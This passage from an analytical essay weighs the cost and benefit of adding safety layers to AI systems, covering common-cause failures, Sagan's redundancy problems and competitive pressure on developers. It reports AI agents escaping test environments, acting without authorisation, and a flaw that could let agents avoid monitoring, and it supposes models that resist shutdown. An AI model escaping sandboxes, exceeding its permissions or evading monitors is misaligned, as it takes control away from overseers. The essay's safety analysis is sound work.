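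Incidents are expensive too. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is 10 to nearly 40 times the value of the free computing METR used in its investigation. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to add safeguards.

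The September pause also led to a security fix that benefited other companies. The agents that tested OpenAI's barriers found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, BNN Bloomberg reported. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

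### What one more layer is worth

A developer can estimate the value of another layer by calculating how much it reduces the expected loss:

expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × loss from one success × joint miss rate

Assume one serious attempt a year, a loss of $1 billion if it succeeds, and a 10% miss rate for every layer. Assume also that 10% of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all the layers. The common-cause formula then gives these results:

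| Number of layers | Joint miss rate | Expected yearly loss | Saved by the last layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $100 million | $900 million |
| 2 | 1.81% | $18.1 million | $81.9 million |
| 3 | 1.07% | $10.7 million | $7.4 million |
| 4 | 1.01% | $10.1 million | $0.7 million |

The second layer would be worth buying at almost any plausible price, but the fourth only if its total cost, including the cost of delays and refusals, were under about $660,000 a year. That would pay for fewer than two of the engineers in the earlier example.

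Making the three existing layers less alike would save more than adding a fourth. Halving the shared portion of their misses, from 10% to 5%, would cut the expected loss from $10.7 million to $5.9 million. That saves about $4.9 million a year, seven times what the fourth layer saves. The developer might do this by training one classifier on different data or moving a monitor to a separate login system. Dung and Mai go further and argue that research should often favour safety techniques that fail differently from the others, even if they fail more often.

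The size of the loss and the number of attempts do not affect this comparison. If the loss were $100 billion, the fourth layer would be worth $66 million a year and the more varied set of three would be worth $490 million. A developer facing that risk has good reason to do both, but it should still start with the shared causes.

The miss rate affects which improvement saves more. If every layer missed half of all attempts, adding a fourth layer would save about $50 million a year, while halving the shared portion of misses would save only $9 million. Most failures would then come from the layers' individual weaknesses rather than shared ones, and another layer would catch some of them. A developer with poor layers should add more or improve them before worrying much about diversity.

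Wrongful refusals can cancel the benefit of a fourth layer. If the layer wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests that the other layers would have allowed, a service with 100 million harmless requests a year would have 50,000 more refusals. The layer would stop being worthwhile if each of those refusals cost the developer more than about $13. With 100 million harmless requests a week, the break-even cost falls to about 26 cents per refusal. The developer could avoid most of these refusals by using the layer only on accounts or tasks that pose a serious risk.

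An average can also mislead when disasters are rare. With three layers, the company's average loss is $10.7 million a year, but it would lose nothing in most years and $1 billion about once in 93 years, which might bankrupt it. A company that cannot survive the loss, or a regulator thinking of harm that money cannot repair, may reasonably pay more for a layer than the table suggests. The inputs are also guesses, since few developers know how many serious attempts they face or what share of their layers' failures has a common cause.

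### One strong layer or several weaker ones

Money spent on a new layer could often have improved an existing one instead. OscarD (2025), in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that people praise layered defence without considering this choice. OscarD accepts the usual reasons for having several layers: the first improvements to each layer tend to be cheap, different layers can use different people's skills, and even a layer that an attacker defeats may delay the attack.

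But a very capable attacker may get through any number of ordinary defences with little extra effort. The essay gives the example of a state with access to unknown software flaws, and says one highly secure layer would be better against it than many consumer security products. A team with only one researcher may also do better to concentrate on one layer, because a person who divides their time may never make enough progress on any of them.

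Chris Leong, replying to the essay, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not see themselves as choosing between many poor barriers and one good one. Zeshen said they add a second barrier because even an excellent one can fail, and that this does not justify weakening either. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so someone still has to choose between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

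Zeshen is right about the principle and OscarD about the budget. The common-cause formula can help with the choice. Compare one layer that misses 1% of attempts with three that each miss 10%, assuming that both options cost the same:

| Shared portion of the three layers' misses | Joint miss rate of the three layers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59% | Three layers |
| 10% | 1.07% | About equal |
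| 20% | 2.05% | One strong layer |

This comparison assumes that the developer is right that its layer misses only 1%. If that estimate is wrong and there is no other layer, nothing will limit the damage. The essay raises a similar problem with arguments that a system is safe. OscarD would prefer one strong argument with easily checked steps to many vaguer ones, but admits that strong arguments are hard to find and may contain an unforeseen mistake.

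OscarD also worries that the approach may lead researchers to build many smaller defences instead of working on the very hard problem of making highly capable AI systems do what people intend. This is tempting because adding a classifier gives a team something to show after a few months, although the classifier can still prevent harm in the meantime.

### How an extra layer can do harm

The calculations above assume that a new layer can at worst be useless. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons accidents, disputes this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he describes three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear sites safer. The new guards can themselves cause a failure, people can do less because they expect others to do the work, and an organisation that feels safer can take more risks.

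The first of these happened at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966. One of the metal plates that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. With guards, the equivalent danger is that one of them works for the other side, and each additional guard increases the chance of hiring such a person.

Software safeguards can create new dangers. A monitor may need to read confidential conversations, and a system that stops dangerous jobs needs authority over every job. Somebody who took control of either would gain more than they could from an ordinary program. METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities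 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In the earlier example, the fourth layer lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by about 0.066 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 1,500. If the layer also introduced a new danger with a greater yearly chance of causing a loss that size, the system would be safer without it.

Extra layers also make a system harder to understand. OscarD points out that more components interact in more ways, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes a mistake in the safety case more likely. Four layers form six pairs that might interfere with each other, and ten form 45. The developer can limit this complexity by giving each layer a simple job and few connections to the rest.

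Sagan's second problem, which he calls social shirking, can affect human reviewers. If one reviewer catches 85% of harmful cases, two equally careful reviewers working independently will catch almost 98%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, the pair will catch 84%, slightly less than one careful reviewer. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second helps only if the second does not assume that someone else has already done the work.

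Sagan's third problem, overcompensation, is that people may use the added protection as a reason to take more risks. A developer with a new monitor might give its agents wider permissions or shorten the tests before a release. This is sometimes sensible, since people put brakes on cars partly so they can drive faster. The mistake is to count the monitor's full benefit in the safety case while also using the monitor to justify the extra risk.

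A layer gives less protection if users can switch it off. If an optional safeguard stops 90% of harmful actions but interrupts people so often that 30% of them disable it, it stops only 63% of harmful actions overall, assuming these are spread evenly among users. On the same assumption, a safeguard that stops 80% and is disabled by only 5% of users would stop 76%. Anthropic found that users of coding agents often do turn off approval requests. A developer can make a safeguard compulsory, but then some customers will move to a product without it.

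Sagan's argument is a reason to be careful about particular additions, not to remove every backup. In OpenAI's July incident, for example, a working monitor behind the sandbox would probably have helped a great deal. The argument applies more strongly to a system that already has several similar layers, because another layer adds so little that a modest new danger can outweigh the benefit.

Dung and Mai suggest avoiding some of the trouble by keeping certain methods in reserve. If the current way of training models began to produce systems that resist being shut down, for example, a developer would benefit from having another method ready. A reserve method still costs money to develop and test, but it does not delay users or interfere with the other layers until the developer needs it.

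### Competition and the safety tax

A developer may refuse to pay for a layer whose benefit to society clearly exceeds its cost. In the example, the second layer costs $20 million and reduces the expected loss by $81.9 million a year. If most of the harm fell on other people and the developer had to pay for only 10% of it, the developer would save $8.2 million a year and have no financial reason to buy the layer. If courts or regulators made it pay for 25% of the harm, it would save $20.5 million, slightly more than the layer costs.

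This incentive is even weaker for a small company, because it cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $50 million would go bankrupt long before it paid for $1 billion of damage. Even if the law held it responsible for all the harm, the second layer would save its owners only about $4.1 million a year.

Competition makes the problem worse. If the layer also slowed the product and $30 million of business moved to a rival without the layer, the company's net cost would rise from $11.8 million a year to $41.8 million. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but more capable ones are so beneficial that many developers would ignore the limit.

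AI companies have allowed for competitive pressure in their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it change its requirements in response to less careful rivals, a clause that drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing the consequences of one developer pausing to put safety measures in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

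This argument has some merit, because if the most careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful one may end up with the most capable models. But every company can make the same argument at once, each citing the others as its reason not to stop.

Companies sometimes give up speed for safety even when no law requires it. OpenAI paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it faced strong competitors each time. But these sacrifices were limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first in August, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

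Under shared rules, a company that paid for a safeguard would no longer lose business to rivals that did without it. In the example, a rule that applied to both companies would cut the cost of acting responsibly from $41.8 million to $11.8 million. Companies would still have to pay for the layer, so they might lobby for a weaker rule. The rule would also need to cover foreign competitors, or the business could move abroad.

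OpenAI now makes a similar case. It argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pauses hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each one. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also plans to work with other developers on voluntary standards, whether or not governments support them, and to seek compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

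A voluntary agreement is easiest to keep when companies give up little by keeping it, and hardest when one of them is about to release a much better model. The companies would need a way to check on each other, such as outside evaluators with access to all of them. A rule should also specify how much protection a developer must achieve but let each developer choose its safeguards, because companies that all installed the same classifier would all have the same gaps. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a developer would have to show to pass it. Until the companies agree on both, none of them can tell whether a rival is keeping to the agreement.
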